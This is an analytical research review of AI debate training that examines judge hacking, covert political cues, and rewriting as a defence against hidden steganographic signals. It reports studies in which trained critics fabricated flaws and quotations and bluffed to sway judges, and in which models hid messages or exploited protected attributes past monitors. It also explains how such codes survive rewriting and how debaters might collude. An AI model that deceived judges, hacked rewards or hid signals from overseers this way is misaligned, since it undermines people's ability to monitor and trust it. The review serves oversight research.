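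The opponent in these experiments, the critic, was supposed to keep the solver honest, but it was also trained to win votes. In preliminary runs without a length limit, its replies grew much longer and it won almost every debate, because the judge favoured longer text. Kenton and colleagues reported in a blog post that accuracy collapsed as a result. They concluded that debate training probably leads to hacking the judge by default unless the designers restrict the players.

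They tried two kinds of restriction, one of which was an instruction. In the standard prompt, they told the critic to act as an "Honest Broker" who confirms correct solutions and criticises only errors that change the answer. The critic often conceded that the solver was right early in training, but rarely did by the end. In other runs, they told the critic never to suggest that a solution was correct. Training produced the same adversarial nitpicking under both prompts.

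The other restriction was a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, enforced by a penalty in the reward. This kept training stable, though at 150 words the critic started using bold text and emphatic language and sometimes dominated the debate. A critic with so few words may also be unable to explain a subtle error.

An identity-neutrality rule is more like the instruction that failed than like a word count, because it depends on how someone interprets the text. The reward also penalized honesty, since a critic that concedes loses votes, and it would penalize neutrality in the same way whenever a cue wins votes.

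Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than fifty words. The critic then relied mainly on bluffing, which easily swayed the judge. The critic invented quotations from the solution, falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and put its accusations in capital letters.

In another test of what reward corrects, they told some critics to mislead the weakened judge, for instance by inventing a flaw in a correct solution. Training overrode similar instructions to the solvers, but the critics kept fabricating errors. A natural reading is that training removed dishonesty only where it lost votes, so it would also leave covert cues in place if judges respond to them.

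Another team ran a similar experiment at about the same time. Kenton and colleagues report that its solver became more accurate while its critic exploited the judge with spurious criticisms, and that judge hacking got worse over training. One difference is that this team used easier problems, most of which its model could already solve at the start. The two experiments' results differ too much to settle how well an opponent protects the judge, but the critic learned to exploit the judge in both.

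Kenton and colleagues argue that the critic doesn't need to be honest. They compare it to a defence attorney who makes the strongest case possible, whatever the truth. After training, they discard everything in the debate except the solver's first answer, so a lying critic does no harm as long as the solver learns to answer correctly.

This defence is weaker for value questions. Suppose a council asks such a system only for a recommendation on apartments. The council would not see the debate or the critic's cues, but those cues would already have affected which recommendations won during training. If the critic could reliably turn conservative judges against proposals that sounded progressive, the solver would learn to sound less progressive.

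Kenton and colleagues doubt that their results carry over easily to subjective domains, where, they write, "the lack of an objective truth anchor" may make it much harder for a model judge to tell a persuasive or flattering argument from a sound one. They call transfer to tasks without checkable answers the most important open question.

### An objection helps only if the judge can check it

An opponent can notice a trick and still fail to convince the judge. Kenton and colleagues saw this when they trained the critic using the correct answers. A critic rewarded for classifying solutions as right or wrong learned to do it reasonably well, but one rewarded for bringing the judge to the right verdict improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge was hard to persuade or its votes were too noisy to learn from.

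Elasky and colleagues examined this gap more closely, without training any models. In their version of debate, one model proposes a solution to a coding or logic problem, and a second copy of the model, the critic, decides whether to agree. A weaker judge then rules on the solution. They compared this with consultancy, which has no critic. They scored the judge by macro-F1, which averages its performance on correct and incorrect solutions so that a judge can't score well by always giving the same verdict.

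They also reviewed transcripts in which the judge reached the right verdict, to see how often it had worked through the problem on its own. The table shows both results.

| Debater and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with a critic (points) | Judge checked for itself, no critic | Judge checked for itself, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
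| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The critic helped in the first three pairs and made no significant difference in the last two. Elasky and colleagues concluded that a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge treats its objection as a claim to check. In the last two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objection without testing it. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, and the first gain fell to 7.3 points when the researchers simplified the judge's prompt.

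*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) describes two cases that show the difference. In the first, a program was supposed to build a tree with a given number of points and a given total size, and the judge accepted it after trying the supplied examples. When a critic argued that the program allowed impossible totals and gave a small example, the judge worked through the example and rejected the program. In the second, a critic correctly pointed out that a program failed when its input was zero, but the judge wrongly replied that the program had a special rule for zero and accepted it.

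A political cue would probably pass the first of these two tests. Language models are trained on a great deal of political writing, so a strong debater may well be better than its judge at spotting conservative or progressive language. The second test is harder to pass. If the opponent writes, "The story about the electrician is there to please conservatives," the judge has no example to work through. She would have to ask herself whether she would have liked the argument as much with a different story, and people aren't always good at knowing why something persuaded them. A model judge could rerun its verdict with another story, but that wouldn't happen in an ordinary debate.

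### When a debater would rather copy the cue

A simple calculation shows how much the opponent has to achieve. Suppose a cue raises a debater's chance of winning by *g* if the opponent doesn't expose it and lowers the chance by *h* if the opponent does. If *e* is the probability of exposure, the cue pays when

(1 − *e*)*g* > *eh*

which is the same as

*e* < *g*/(*g* + *h*)

If *g* = 0.05 and *h* = 0.10 (invented values), a debater loses twice as much when caught as it gains when the cue goes undetected. The cue then helps the debater on average if the probability of exposure is below one third.

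For an exposure to succeed, the opponent must notice the cue and the judge must accept the accusation, so *e* has to include both. Van der Does and colleagues estimate that outsiders pick up a covert signal about half the time. If we use that as a rough figure for the opponent, the judge would have to accept two out of three accusations for *e* to reach one third. A trained model might notice far more than half of the cues, in which case the judge could accept a smaller share of accusations.

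The order of speeches also matters. Nobody can answer the last speech, so *e* is zero for any cue in it. In Kenton and colleagues' main experiment, the critic always spoke last, so it could use whatever worked in that speech without being answered. Having both sides write their final speeches at the same time would remove one side's advantage, but neither could then answer cues in the other's final speech.

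So far, the calculation assumes that the opponent will try to expose the cue. But it could also use the cue itself. Suppose that each debater wins half the time when neither uses the cue, and that two debaters using it cancel each other out. With the same invented values, the first debater's chance of winning depends on the reply:

| Opponent's reply | First debater's chance of winning |
|---|---|
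| Ignores the cue | 55% |
| Tries to expose it and fails | 55% |
| Exposes it successfully | 40% |
| Copies it | 50% |

If the opponent tries to expose the cue, the first debater wins with an average probability of 0.55 − 0.15*e*. This is below 50% only when *e* is above one third. An opponent that wants to win should therefore try to expose the cue when *e* is above one third and copy it when *e* is below. The threshold is the same as before because the game is zero-sum. Whenever the cue helps the first debater despite the risk of exposure, the opponent does better by copying it.

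Copying can produce a stable arrangement in which both debaters break the rule. Neither gains from the cue, but either would lose five percentage points by giving it up alone. The verdicts might even look fair, since both sides use the cue equally. In the apartment debate, one side can appeal to an owner's right to build and the other to a neighbourhood's right to run its own affairs, and both will sound conservative. Copying is harder on other questions, such as inheritance tax, where a debater arguing for a higher rate will struggle to sound as conservative as its opponent.

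Something close to this happened in Kenton and colleagues' debates. When they gave the solver a rebuttal in front of the weakened judge, the solver used capital letters and bold text like the critic, and added accusations against the critic. Because one model played both roles, a habit it learned as critic may have been easy to use as solver. The same is true of self-play whenever the debaters share parameters, so we should expect tricks to spread between them.

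Still, the weakened judge was more reliable with the rebuttal, and the solver became almost as accurate as it had been with the standard judge and no rebuttal. Both sides shouted, but they also gave the judge mathematical details, which seemed to influence its verdicts. An opponent can thus improve verdicts without stopping the rhetoric. That may be good enough for someone who only wants correct answers, but an identity-neutrality rule is meant to stop the rhetoric itself.

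### What happens when someone names a coded appeal

Political scientists have studied the effect of exposing covert appeals in human campaigns, mainly appeals about race. The best-known case that exposure works is Tali Mendelberg's *The Race Card* (2001). She argued that a coded racial appeal influences white American voters only while they don't notice that it is about race. In her account, most of them believe in racial equality, so they reject the appeal once someone makes its meaning plain.

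One of Mendelberg's examples is the 1988 presidential campaign, in which Republicans attacked Michael Dukakis over William Horton, a Black prisoner who had committed violent crimes while on leave from a Massachusetts prison. Late in the campaign, Jesse Jackson called the attack racist. Mendelberg found that white voters' racial attitudes were more closely tied to their choice of candidate before the accusation than after. This fits her theory, but a campaign changes in many ways in its last weeks, so the comparison can't show that the accusation was the cause.

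She also ran experiments with mock news reports about a candidate who criticised welfare. Racial attitudes influenced support for the candidate more when the report showed Black welfare recipients without mentioning race than when the candidate mentioned race openly.

Gregory Huber and John Lapinski challenged this in *The "Race Card" Revisited* (2006). They ran two large survey experiments with national samples and found that coded appeals were no better than open ones at making people's racial attitudes affect their policy opinions. If voters respond to both kinds, explaining the code to them won't accomplish much. Later experiments by Nicholas Valentino, Fabian Neuner and Matthew Vandenbroek (2018) found that white Americans no longer rejected open racial appeals in the way Mendelberg's theory predicted.

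These experiments mostly compare a candidate's coded words with the same candidate's open words. An opponent's accusation is slightly different because a voter can dismiss it as a campaign tactic. The experiments still suggest that exposing a cue works only when the audience disapproves of what the cue signals. Many people feel they shouldn't vote on racial grounds, but far fewer are ashamed to favour someone who shares their politics, so a conservative judge who learns that a debater has been sounding conservative may not mind.

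In the calculation above, this would make *h* small. If the debater loses only 0.02 from exposure instead of 0.10, the cue helps the debater on average until the probability of exposure reaches 71%. Instructing the judge to vote against any debater caught signalling a group could raise *h* again, but a human judge might not follow that instruction when she likes the argument.

Accusing an opponent of using covert cues can also work as an identity cue. If a debater says "My opponent is trying to sound conservative," a conservative judge may infer that the opponent is on her side and the accuser isn't, even if she missed the original cue. A progressive judge may see the accuser as an ally. Debaters could therefore learn to make accusations because of what they signal, whether or not they are true.

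False accusations would be hard to rule out, because a covert cue can also be a real reason. An opponent could accuse almost any debater of signalling if it argued from property rights. If judges punished exposed cues severely, training would reward opponents for alleging cues everywhere, much as it taught Kenton and colleagues' critic to find flaws in correct solutions. Debaters might respond by avoiding good arguments that one political side happens to favour.

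A safer reply for an opponent is to attack the cue's relevance without mentioning the group. It could point out that one retired electrician's story gives the council no information about rents across the city. The judge can check this objection, and it breaks no rule. It reduces the story's weight as evidence, but it might not undo the sympathy the story has already created.

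## The case that rewriting removes hidden signals

An opponent can attack a cue only after the debater has used it, and by then the judge may already like the argument. With rewriting, another model restates each speech before the judge reads it, so she gets the debater's case in words the debater didn't choose. This should work best against hidden codes, because they depend on details such as word choice, order and formatting, which a rewriter can replace without changing the argument.

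### Why new wording should defeat a code

A rewriter rewords everything the debaters say, so it can remove codes that nobody has thought of, while a detector can block only the codes it recognises. Rewriting also treats both debaters alike, and the judge doesn't have to decide whether an accusation of signalling is fair, because the suspect wording never reaches her.

If the rewriter is in place during training, it also takes away the reward for using a code. Suppose a debater writes a speech *y* and the judge reads a restated version, *P*(*y*). Now take another speech, *y*′, that makes the same case and differs only in details that the rewriter replaces. The restated versions will be alike apart from chance differences, so both speeches earn the same reward on average:

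E[*r*(*P*(*y*))] = E[*r*(*P*(*y*′))]

If the rewriter replaces the details that carry a hidden signal, a speech with the signal earns the same reward as an otherwise identical speech without it, so training can't reinforce the signal.

The rewriter doesn't have to be as capable as the debaters, since restating an argument is usually easier than inventing one. In *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, Roger and Greenblatt (2023) argue that the rewriter should be weaker, because a model that can't read a code is unlikely to preserve it. They estimated that having GPT-3.5-Turbo restate GPT-4's answers would add about 5% to the cost at the prices of the time.

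### How much hidden information gets through

Roger and Greenblatt also seem to have been the first to measure this defence. They measured hidden information in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Picking out one of *N* equally likely possibilities takes log₂ *N* bits, so three bits can distinguish eight possibilities.

Their test had four steps:

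1. A program built around a language model answers a question and hides a random string of bits in the answer.
2. Another model restates the answer.
3. A decoder that knows the code tries to recover the bits from the restated answer.
4. GPT-4 compares the answers with a reference answer, to show how much quality the code and the rewriting cost.

The researchers used 256 open-ended requests and 254 maths questions. They wrote the codes themselves instead of waiting for a model to invent them, and made them as strong as they could. They did this to get a cautious estimate, since their programs could carry out procedures that a model might not manage alone.

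If a code hides *n* bits and the decoder recovers the whole message with frequency *f*, the estimated amount of information that gets through is

*C* = *n* − *f* log₂(1/*f*) − (1 − *f*) log₂[(2ⁿ − 1)/(1 − *f*)]

The two subtracted terms measure how uncertain the message remains after decoding. For example, a 30-bit message that arrives intact 5% of the time counts as about 1.2 bits.

Before rewriting, some codes hid several bits in each answer without noticeably reducing its quality. After rewriting, Roger and Greenblatt found that almost every code carried less than 2 bits per answer, or about 3 bits per kilobyte of text. Only the codes that damaged the answers most carried more than 1 bit. The researchers also tried penalising answers that looked suspicious, but one code adapted to this check still carried an average of 2 bits after rewriting.

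The maths answers lost little quality, but rewriting lowered the models' scores on the open-ended requests by 8%. Speeches about housing policy are more like the open-ended requests, so we should expect some loss in debate too.

### One bit is enough to name a side

Roger and Greenblatt wanted to prevent hidden reasoning, in which a model conceals the intermediate steps it uses to reach an answer. Hidden reasoning takes many bits because the model has to record the result of each step, whereas a debater needs only one bit to signal which of two parties it sides with.

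Another of their experiments shows the difference. They trained GPT-3.5-Turbo to give political answers that matched the user's views. The user never named a party, but gave a birth year and an opinion of the president elected when they were a certain age. To tell whether the user was liberal or conservative, the model had to work out which of 18 elections this was. Without intermediate reasoning, its answers matched the user's views 54% of the time. When the researchers taught it to hide the election year in harmless-looking text, the figure rose to 80%, although the model didn't learn the skill reliably in two of the six training runs.

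The hidden step, the election year, had 18 possible values, so encoding it takes about 4.2 bits. The conclusion, liberal or conservative, takes one bit. A filter that limits each answer to 2 bits would leave enough room for the conclusion but not for the year. The same would be true even of a 150-word speech (roughly 900 characters), which could still hold between 2 and 3 bits at 3 bits per kilobyte.

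A signal can also be useful when it carries less than a full bit. If a reader picks the right one of two equally likely parties with probability *p*, the text has given her

1 + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

bits about the party. A hint that is right 90% of the time carries 0.53 bits, and one that is right 75% of the time carries only 0.19. Suppose that a correct reading raises the debater's chance of winning by 5 percentage points and a wrong one lowers it by 5. The hint that is right 75% of the time is then worth 2.5 points on average, which is enough for training to reinforce.

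A judge can also combine hints from several speeches. If three speeches each contain an independent hint of that quality and she goes with the majority, she identifies the side 84% of the time. Roger and Greenblatt proposed rewriting a long chain of reasoning at several points because each step of hidden reasoning depends on the one before, and rewriting can break that connection. This reason doesn't apply to a debater that repeats the same bit in every speech, because the repeated hints don't depend on each other.

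But their measurements don't prove that a party label would get through. A reader who wanted just one bit of the 30-bit message would know it 5% of the time and otherwise have to guess, so she would be right only 52.5% of the time. A code designed for a single bit would probably do better, because it could repeat that bit throughout the speech.

Passing a covert group signal also seems easier to learn than reasoning in hidden form, which nobody has yet observed in a production model. Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026), in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, found that models learn to pass hidden messages far more readily than they learn hidden reasoning. They deliberately elicited both skills, so their results show what models can learn, not what debate training would teach them.

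### A direct test with a group signal

*A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) tested rewriting on a signal with only two values, a loan applicant's nationality (English or Welsh). In the task, adapted from *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a model summarises a loan application and then decides from the summary alone whether to grant the loan. Nationality always determined the correct decision, while the applicant's finances predicted it only about 70% of the time. A summary that secretly conveyed nationality could therefore raise accuracy from about 70% to 100%.

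The researchers trained models to convey nationality in six ways, two through formatting, two through word choice or grammar, and two through meaning. All six worked perfectly before rewriting. The researchers had a model restate 1,000 new summaries of each kind. The light version of the rewriter kept the text's structure and details. The thorough version had instructions to disrupt every channel it could while preserving the content.

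| Where the signal was | Correct decisions before rewriting | After light rewriting | After thorough rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting | 100% | 96–100% | 61–74% |
| Word choice or grammar | 100% | 50–84% | 38–52% |
| Meaning | 100% | 100% | 95–100% |

Light rewriting fully removed only one of the six signals. Thorough rewriting worked much better on signals in formatting and wording, but it barely affected signals in the meaning, even though it changed most of the text. In the two sets of summaries with signals in the meaning, 68% and 83% of the adjacent word pairs were new. As Anwar and colleagues point out, a rewriter that preserves the meaning of a text has to preserve any signal in that meaning.

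The lowest figure in the table, 38%, is also weaker evidence that rewriting removes the signal than it looks. A model that had lost the signal and guessed would be right about half the time. A result well below that suggests the rewriter partly reversed the signal instead of erasing it, in which case a reader who learned to give the opposite answer would be right about 62% of the time.

Neither this test nor the earlier one let the writer learn from the rewriter. Roger and Greenblatt deliberately left out tricks aimed at a particular rewriter's habits because they assumed developers would train the rewriter after the main model was finished. In debate training, however, the debater keeps learning while the rewriter is in place, and each verdict reinforces whatever got through. By the equation above, rewriting would still protect against signals in the details it replaces, but training would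 be a good way to find the details it misses.

Designers could respond by improving the rewriter. Zhou and May (2026), in *Conceptual Steganography*, found that signals in the pattern of a model's reasoning survive rewriting better than signals in keywords, but that a rewriter that targets the strategy can close much of the channel. To use such a rewriter in debate, designers would first have to know or guess which strategy the debaters had learned.

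### Thorough rewriting damages arguments

The thorough rewriter removed more of the signals in wording, but it also made mistakes. Anwar and colleagues had a model compare 600 summaries with their restated versions and found damaged content in 16% of them, against about 3% with the light rewriter. Exact sums became approximate or disappeared. In one case, the rewriter kept an annual expense figure but called it monthly, making the expenses twelve times too high.

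These errors mainly affected decisions about bad applications. The researchers gave another model summaries that contained no hidden signal, so that any change in its decisions came from the rewriting. After thorough rewriting, the share of good applications it accepted rose from 71% to 74%, while the share of bad ones it rejected fell from 67% to 59%. Anwar and colleagues attribute this to the loss of unfavourable details, such as high expenses.

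A similar bias could affect debates. A debater who argues from exact figures on rents and traffic could lose more from vague rewriting than one who appeals to a general principle. Designers could let debaters correct the restated speech before the judge reads it, but a debater rewarded for winning might keep asking for corrections until the speech contained its cue again.

Rewriting can hurt performance even more when models have to work together. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) describes a test with ChatDev, in which several AI agents develop software together. Without rewriting, the agents fully succeeded in 15 of 50 attempts to build small games and other programs. When another model restated their messages, they succeeded in only 4. A rewriter that took the context into account did no better, with 3 successes, and outright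 failures rose from 16 to 33. Some covert channels remained open despite the rewriting.

This is probably a worse case than debate, because a programmer who receives one wrong detail may write a program that doesn't run, while a judge can often follow an argument with a detail missing. Still, if a debate depends on a precise number, as Kenton and colleagues' maths debates often did, one careless restatement could decide the outcome.

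### Who could read the code

A code that gets past the rewriter still can't influence the verdict unless its reader has the key. Anwar and colleagues turn this into a test. They give the same text to a reader with the key and to a similar reader without it, and measure how much each one gains from the text:

Δ = *I*(key) − *I*(no key)

Here *I* could be the increase in a reader's accuracy from seeing the text. If both readers gain equally, Δ is zero and the text contains no hidden code in this sense, though it may still contain a cue that anyone can understand.

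In the loan experiment, the models with the key made the right decision every time. The hidden signals didn't help a model without the key. It was right 66% to 74% of the time on four of the six kinds of summary, close to its 68% on ordinary summaries, and about 50% of the time on the other two.

This included one of the signals carried by the meaning, a favourable or unfavourable reading of the same facts. A signal can therefore survive rewriting without influencing every reader. This reader had practised on ordinary summaries and may have learned to look at the finances and ignore the slant.

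#### A frozen judge

A frozen judge isn't updated during training, so it can't learn what a new signal means. A debater can only discover patterns that already influence the judge. The frozen judge in Kenton and colleagues' experiments preferred longer text, for example, but length doesn't signal a party. A pattern signals a party only if the judge already associates the two, and judges are much more likely to associate a party with familiar ideas and phrases than with arbitrary details of wording.

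Human judges could in principle learn a code over many debates, but only if they had a reason to connect it with a group. Training against either kind of judge should therefore favour framing, examples and moral vocabulary over hidden code.

Another of Anwar and colleagues' experiments shows how a signal can work without a key. They trained a model to write summaries of English and Welsh applicants' loan applications in different tones, and penalised it for mentioning nationality. A copy of the model without this training predicted the loan decision from the summaries with 88% accuracy, the same as the trained model. The tone was enough for both to predict the decision, even though neither could identify the applicant's nationality from the summary or which group the writer was favouring.

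#### A judge related to the debaters

A judge from the same model family as a debater may be better at decoding that debater's hidden signals. When Anwar and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4.1 to write coded messages, ordinary GPT-4.1 models recovered more of the hidden content than GPT-5 models did. The researchers suggest that models from one family may share habits that help them read each other's codes, but they also note that the newer models may have stricter safeguards. Either way, a judge from a different family seems safer.

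Training the judge alongside the debaters would be riskier, because the judge could then learn the key to their code. Whether it would do so depends on its reward. If the designers train it to predict the verdicts of partisan human judges, a code that conveyed which side a debater seems to be on would help it. If they train it on questions with known answers, the code would help only if it correlated with the correct answers.

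In the original loan task, one model wrote the summary and made the decision, so writer and reader shared a reward. Farquhar and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to exploit nationality even though it received approval feedback on each step. According to Anwar and colleagues, the model first used tone, which other models could read, and switched to a signal that an untrained model couldn't read only after much more training. Their own shorter version of the experiment reached only the first stage. It seems a hidden code can develop from an ordinary cue, but only with long training and a reader that benefits from learning it.

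Designers could prevent this by freezing the judge or occasionally replacing it with one from another family. They could also compare the two judges' verdicts on the same speeches, as in the test above. A consistent difference would suggest which speeches to check for a code, but it wouldn't prove that the debaters were using one, since the judges might differ in ability or politics.

Designers could also train the rewriter to reveal codes instead of destroying them. In an experiment on tracking coin flips, Anwar and colleagues rewarded a rewriter for making the text as useful to an outsider as it was to the model that knew the code. The rewriter nearly eliminated the difference in usefulness. In debate, this would turn a hidden code into an open cue that a detector could catch. But the designers would need a reader that knew the code, and they would have one only if they already suspected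 a particular judge.

#### The opposing debater

The opponent is the reader most likely to be able to decode a hidden signal, because in self-play the model can use anything it learns about writing a code to read one. But debaters have little reason to send each other messages, since a message that helped the opponent win would hurt the sender by the same amount.

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues review research suggesting that models could collude through messages that look harmless. Zero-sum reward works against this by removing the common interest that would make collusion worthwhile.

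Penalties can bring some of that common interest back. If each debater also pays the detector penalty λ*d*, the two rewards add up to

(*r* − λ*d*₁) + (1 − *r* − λ*d*₂) = 1 − λ(*d*₁ + *d*₂)

where *r* is the first debater's share of the votes and *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the two debaters' detector scores. The votes still cancel out, but both debaters gain if they can avoid flags together. Imagine that λ is 0.1 and that accusing an opponent of signalling to conservatives earns a score of 1, because the accusation names a group. Two debaters who accuse each other equally effectively would each earn 0.4, and two who kept quiet would each earn 0.5. They would both benefit from a truce, and the judge would hear about fewer cues.

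Such a truce would be fragile, because a debater would gain by breaking it if an accusation raised its share of the votes by more than 0.1. Collusion between opponents is therefore possible under an identity-neutrality rule, but it is a smaller worry than a judge who responds to the cues directly.

### What remains after rewriting

Rewriting is a promising defence against hidden code, especially when the judge is frozen and comes from another model family. But the debater still chooses the subject of its argument, and a faithful rewriter has to keep that subject. If a debater argues that the city should stop telling owners what to build on their own land, the rewriter can replace every word and the argument will still be about owners' rights. It might change "liberty" to "freedom", but a conservative judge would probably recognise the appeal in either version.

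Examples are hard to rewrite for a related reason. Roger and Greenblatt note that a weak rewriter may detect that an example could carry hidden information but be unable to produce another that works as well. They suggest penalising the models that write the answers, which correspond to debaters here, for using unusual examples when a standard one exists. That might work for a scientific concept with a textbook example. The apartment debate has no standard example, and a rewriter that replaced the retired electrician with the nursing aide would exchange one political signal for another.

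## Whether judges reward identity cues when no group is named

A covert cue that survives rewriting affects training only if it changes verdicts. Otherwise the reward has nothing to reinforce.

Researchers have studied this with label experiments and wording experiments. Label experiments keep the text the same and change the party, country or organisation it supposedly comes from. Wording experiments name no group and change how the text makes its case. An identity-neutrality rule already bans labels, so label experiments only measure how a judge would react if she knew the debater's group for certain. Wording experiments come closer to covert cues, but some wordings persuade everybody, regardless of group.

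An identity cue has to work better on one group than on another. Let *C*(con) be the share of conservative judges who vote for a debater that uses conservative wording, and *C*(prog) the share who vote for it when it makes the same case in progressive wording. *P*(con) and *P*(prog) are the same shares among progressive judges. The effect of the cue is then

*D* = [*C*(con) − *C*(prog)] − [*P*(con) − *P*(prog)]

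Suppose the conservative wording wins 56% of conservative judges and 52% of progressive ones, while the progressive wording wins 50% of each. *D* is the conservative wording's 6-point advantage among conservative judges minus its 2-point advantage among progressive ones, or 4 points. The 2 points it gains with both groups are ordinary persuasiveness.

A positive *D* still can't tell us whether conservative judges liked the debater's apparent group or just care more about property rights.

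### Party labels and human judges

There is strong evidence that group labels influence people's judgments. *Party Over Policy* (Cohen, 2003) found in four studies that people's attitudes to a social policy depended almost entirely on their own party's stated position. This outweighed both the policy's content and their own ideology, even when they were thinking hard about the policy. Participants denied that their party had influenced them but believed that it influenced other people.

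Cohen's fourth study suggests how this happens. The label changed what people assumed the policy would do and what moral meaning they saw in it. A judge in the apartment debate might assume that a conservative plan leaves developers alone and that a progressive plan limits rents, although neither debater mentioned developers or rent limits. A covert cue could work the same way if it led her to the same assumptions.

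However, people in Cohen's study learned from the labels what their party wanted. A covert cue only suggests which group the debater belongs to, and a judge may know that her party disagrees with the debater on this question. An experiment by Hanel and colleagues, described in Loi's *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026), is a closer match. Democrats and Republicans agreed more with sayings unrelated to party politics when they were told that the sayings came from a politician of their own party.

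NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026) reports a more recent study by Ryan McKay and a colleague, in which clear information about a policy made people less likely to follow their party. Encouraging people to think harder had no measurable effect. These results are fairly encouraging for debate, because two debaters who argue about a policy supply a lot of information about it, but less so for designers who hope to solve the problem by telling judges to think carefully.

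A covert cue should also have a weaker effect than a label, because some judges will miss it. In van der Does and colleagues' experiment with tweets, members of a group picked up a covert signal about 60% of the time. If a label would win a debater five extra votes from every hundred allied judges, a cue noticed that often would win about three. This assumes that judges who notice the cue react as they would to the label and that the rest ignore it.

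### Moral wording and human readers

Most wording experiments on politics build on moral foundations theory, which divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. According to the theory, liberals rely mainly on care and fairness, while conservatives draw on all five more evenly and lean somewhat towards the last three. A speaker can therefore try moral reframing, arguing for a position in terms of the audience's values instead of the speaker's own. Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer reported in 2015 that arguments become more effective when they match the audience's morals. If that holds generally, a debater could use moral vocabulary to win votes without naming any group.

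Alshomary, El Baff and colleagues (2022), in *The Moral Debater*, tested this with Project Debater, an IBM system that builds arguments from newspaper sentences. They added a classifier that labels each sentence by its moral concern. For each side of ten controversial topics, the system produced three arguments. One used sentences about care and fairness, another used sentences about loyalty, authority and purity, and the third used sentences regardless of moral concern. Three strongly liberal and three strongly conservative Americans then ranked each set from 1 (most effective) to 3 (least effective). The table gives the average ranks.

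| Readers | Care and fairness | Loyalty, authority and purity | Any morals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 1.80 | 2.17 | 2.03 |
| Conservatives | 1.63 | 2.23 | 2.13 |

Liberals and conservatives both ranked the care and fairness arguments highest. If moral vocabulary worked as a group signal, conservatives should have favored the loyalty, authority and purity arguments more than liberals did. Instead, those arguments trailed the care and fairness ones by more among conservatives (0.60 of a rank) than among liberals (0.37). When the arguments challenged their own position, conservatives ranked the loyalty, authority and purity arguments slightly above arguments that could draw on any morals, but still below the care and fairness ones.

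This is weak evidence against covert cues. Only six people took part, and the arguments meant to stress loyalty, authority and purity had about the same share of these conservative morals as the arguments that could use any morals. When two of the researchers marked the passages that expressed a moral concern, these three morals made up 66% of the passages in the first kind of argument and 68% in the second. Conservatives therefore had little reason to prefer either kind. The researchers also rated the loyalty, authority and purity arguments as less well argued than the care and fairness ones, at 3.8 against 4.2 on a five-point scale.

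Alshomary and colleagues' agreement scores probably aren't evidence that readers share the tastes of their political side. The study measured agreement with Kendall's *W*, which runs from 0 to 1, and found 0.29 for all six readers, 0.35 for the liberals and 0.51 for the conservatives. The scores within each side are higher, but *W* tends to be higher in small groups. If *m* people rank at random, its expected value is 1/*m*, which is 0.17 for six people and 0.33 for three. The liberals therefore agreed with each other about as much as chance would predict.

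The experiment also changed the reasons given, not just the wording. The arguments against globalisation built on loyalty, authority and purity included the claim that globalisation had undermined old traditions, while those built on care and fairness covered gender inequality and harm to indigenous peoples. Readers may have found one set of reasons better. A debater that learned to use moral vocabulary would probably change its reasons too, so this makes the experiment more realistic but harder to interpret.

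A much larger study counts against moral reframing. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models talk to 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. The researchers randomly assigned each model one of eight prompts. The basic prompt told it only to be as persuasive as possible, and the others added a strategy such as storytelling, moral reframing or providing facts and evidence.

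The basic prompt moved opinions by 8.34 points compared with a control group. The prompt that asked for facts and evidence moved them 2.29 points more than the basic prompt (95% confidence interval 1.84 to 2.75), while the moral reframing prompt did significantly worse than the basic one. In general, strategies that produced more checkable claims persuaded people more, by about 0.30 points per claim. Moral reframing may have done worse because discussing values left less room for facts.

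The researchers also gave some models information about the person they were talking to. In the simplest version, the model saw the participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it. In more complex versions, the training data also included demographic details, ideology and party. Personalisation added 0.43 points (0.22 to 0.64) on average across all methods, and no single method added more than 1 point. Any benefit from using someone's party to choose words that appealed to that party was therefore small.

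These averages cover people of all political views, so moral reframing could have worked on some and backfired on others. The models were also told to reframe, and they may have done it clumsily. A trained debater would keep only the moral vocabulary that won votes. Participants also heard only one side. When two debaters offer equally good evidence, a judge might rely more on which of them sounds like her.

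### Source labels and model judges

Language models react to labels too. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models write 4,800 short statements on 24 sensitive topics. Each model then rated how far it agreed with every statement under ten conditions, giving 192,000 ratings in total. One condition named no source, and the other nine attributed the statement to a person, a person from a particular country or an AI model, whether or not this was true.

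When no source was given, the models' average agreement with one another's statements was above 90%. Attributing a statement to "a person from China" lowered the ratings that all four models gave. The effect was largest for Deepseek Reasoner, a Chinese model, whose ratings fell by 6.18% across all topics and by 24.43% on politics and international relations. On those topics, Grok 2's ratings fell by 14.22% and o3-mini's by 2.64%, while Mistral's fall of 4.51% was not statistically significant.

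Germani and Spitale call this an anti-Chinese bias, but Loi argues that their own best example suggests something narrower, that the model penalised a mismatch between the speaker and the opinion. Deepseek Reasoner rated a statement in favour of Taiwan's independence 85% when it came from "a person" and 0% when it came from "a person from China". Its stated reason was that a Chinese person should be expected to support Beijing's position. Loi's explanation also fits another of Germani and Spitale's results. On the war in Gaza, the Chinese label slightly raised Deepseek Reasoner's ratings and the American label slightly lowered them, which a general bias against Chinese speakers would not predict.

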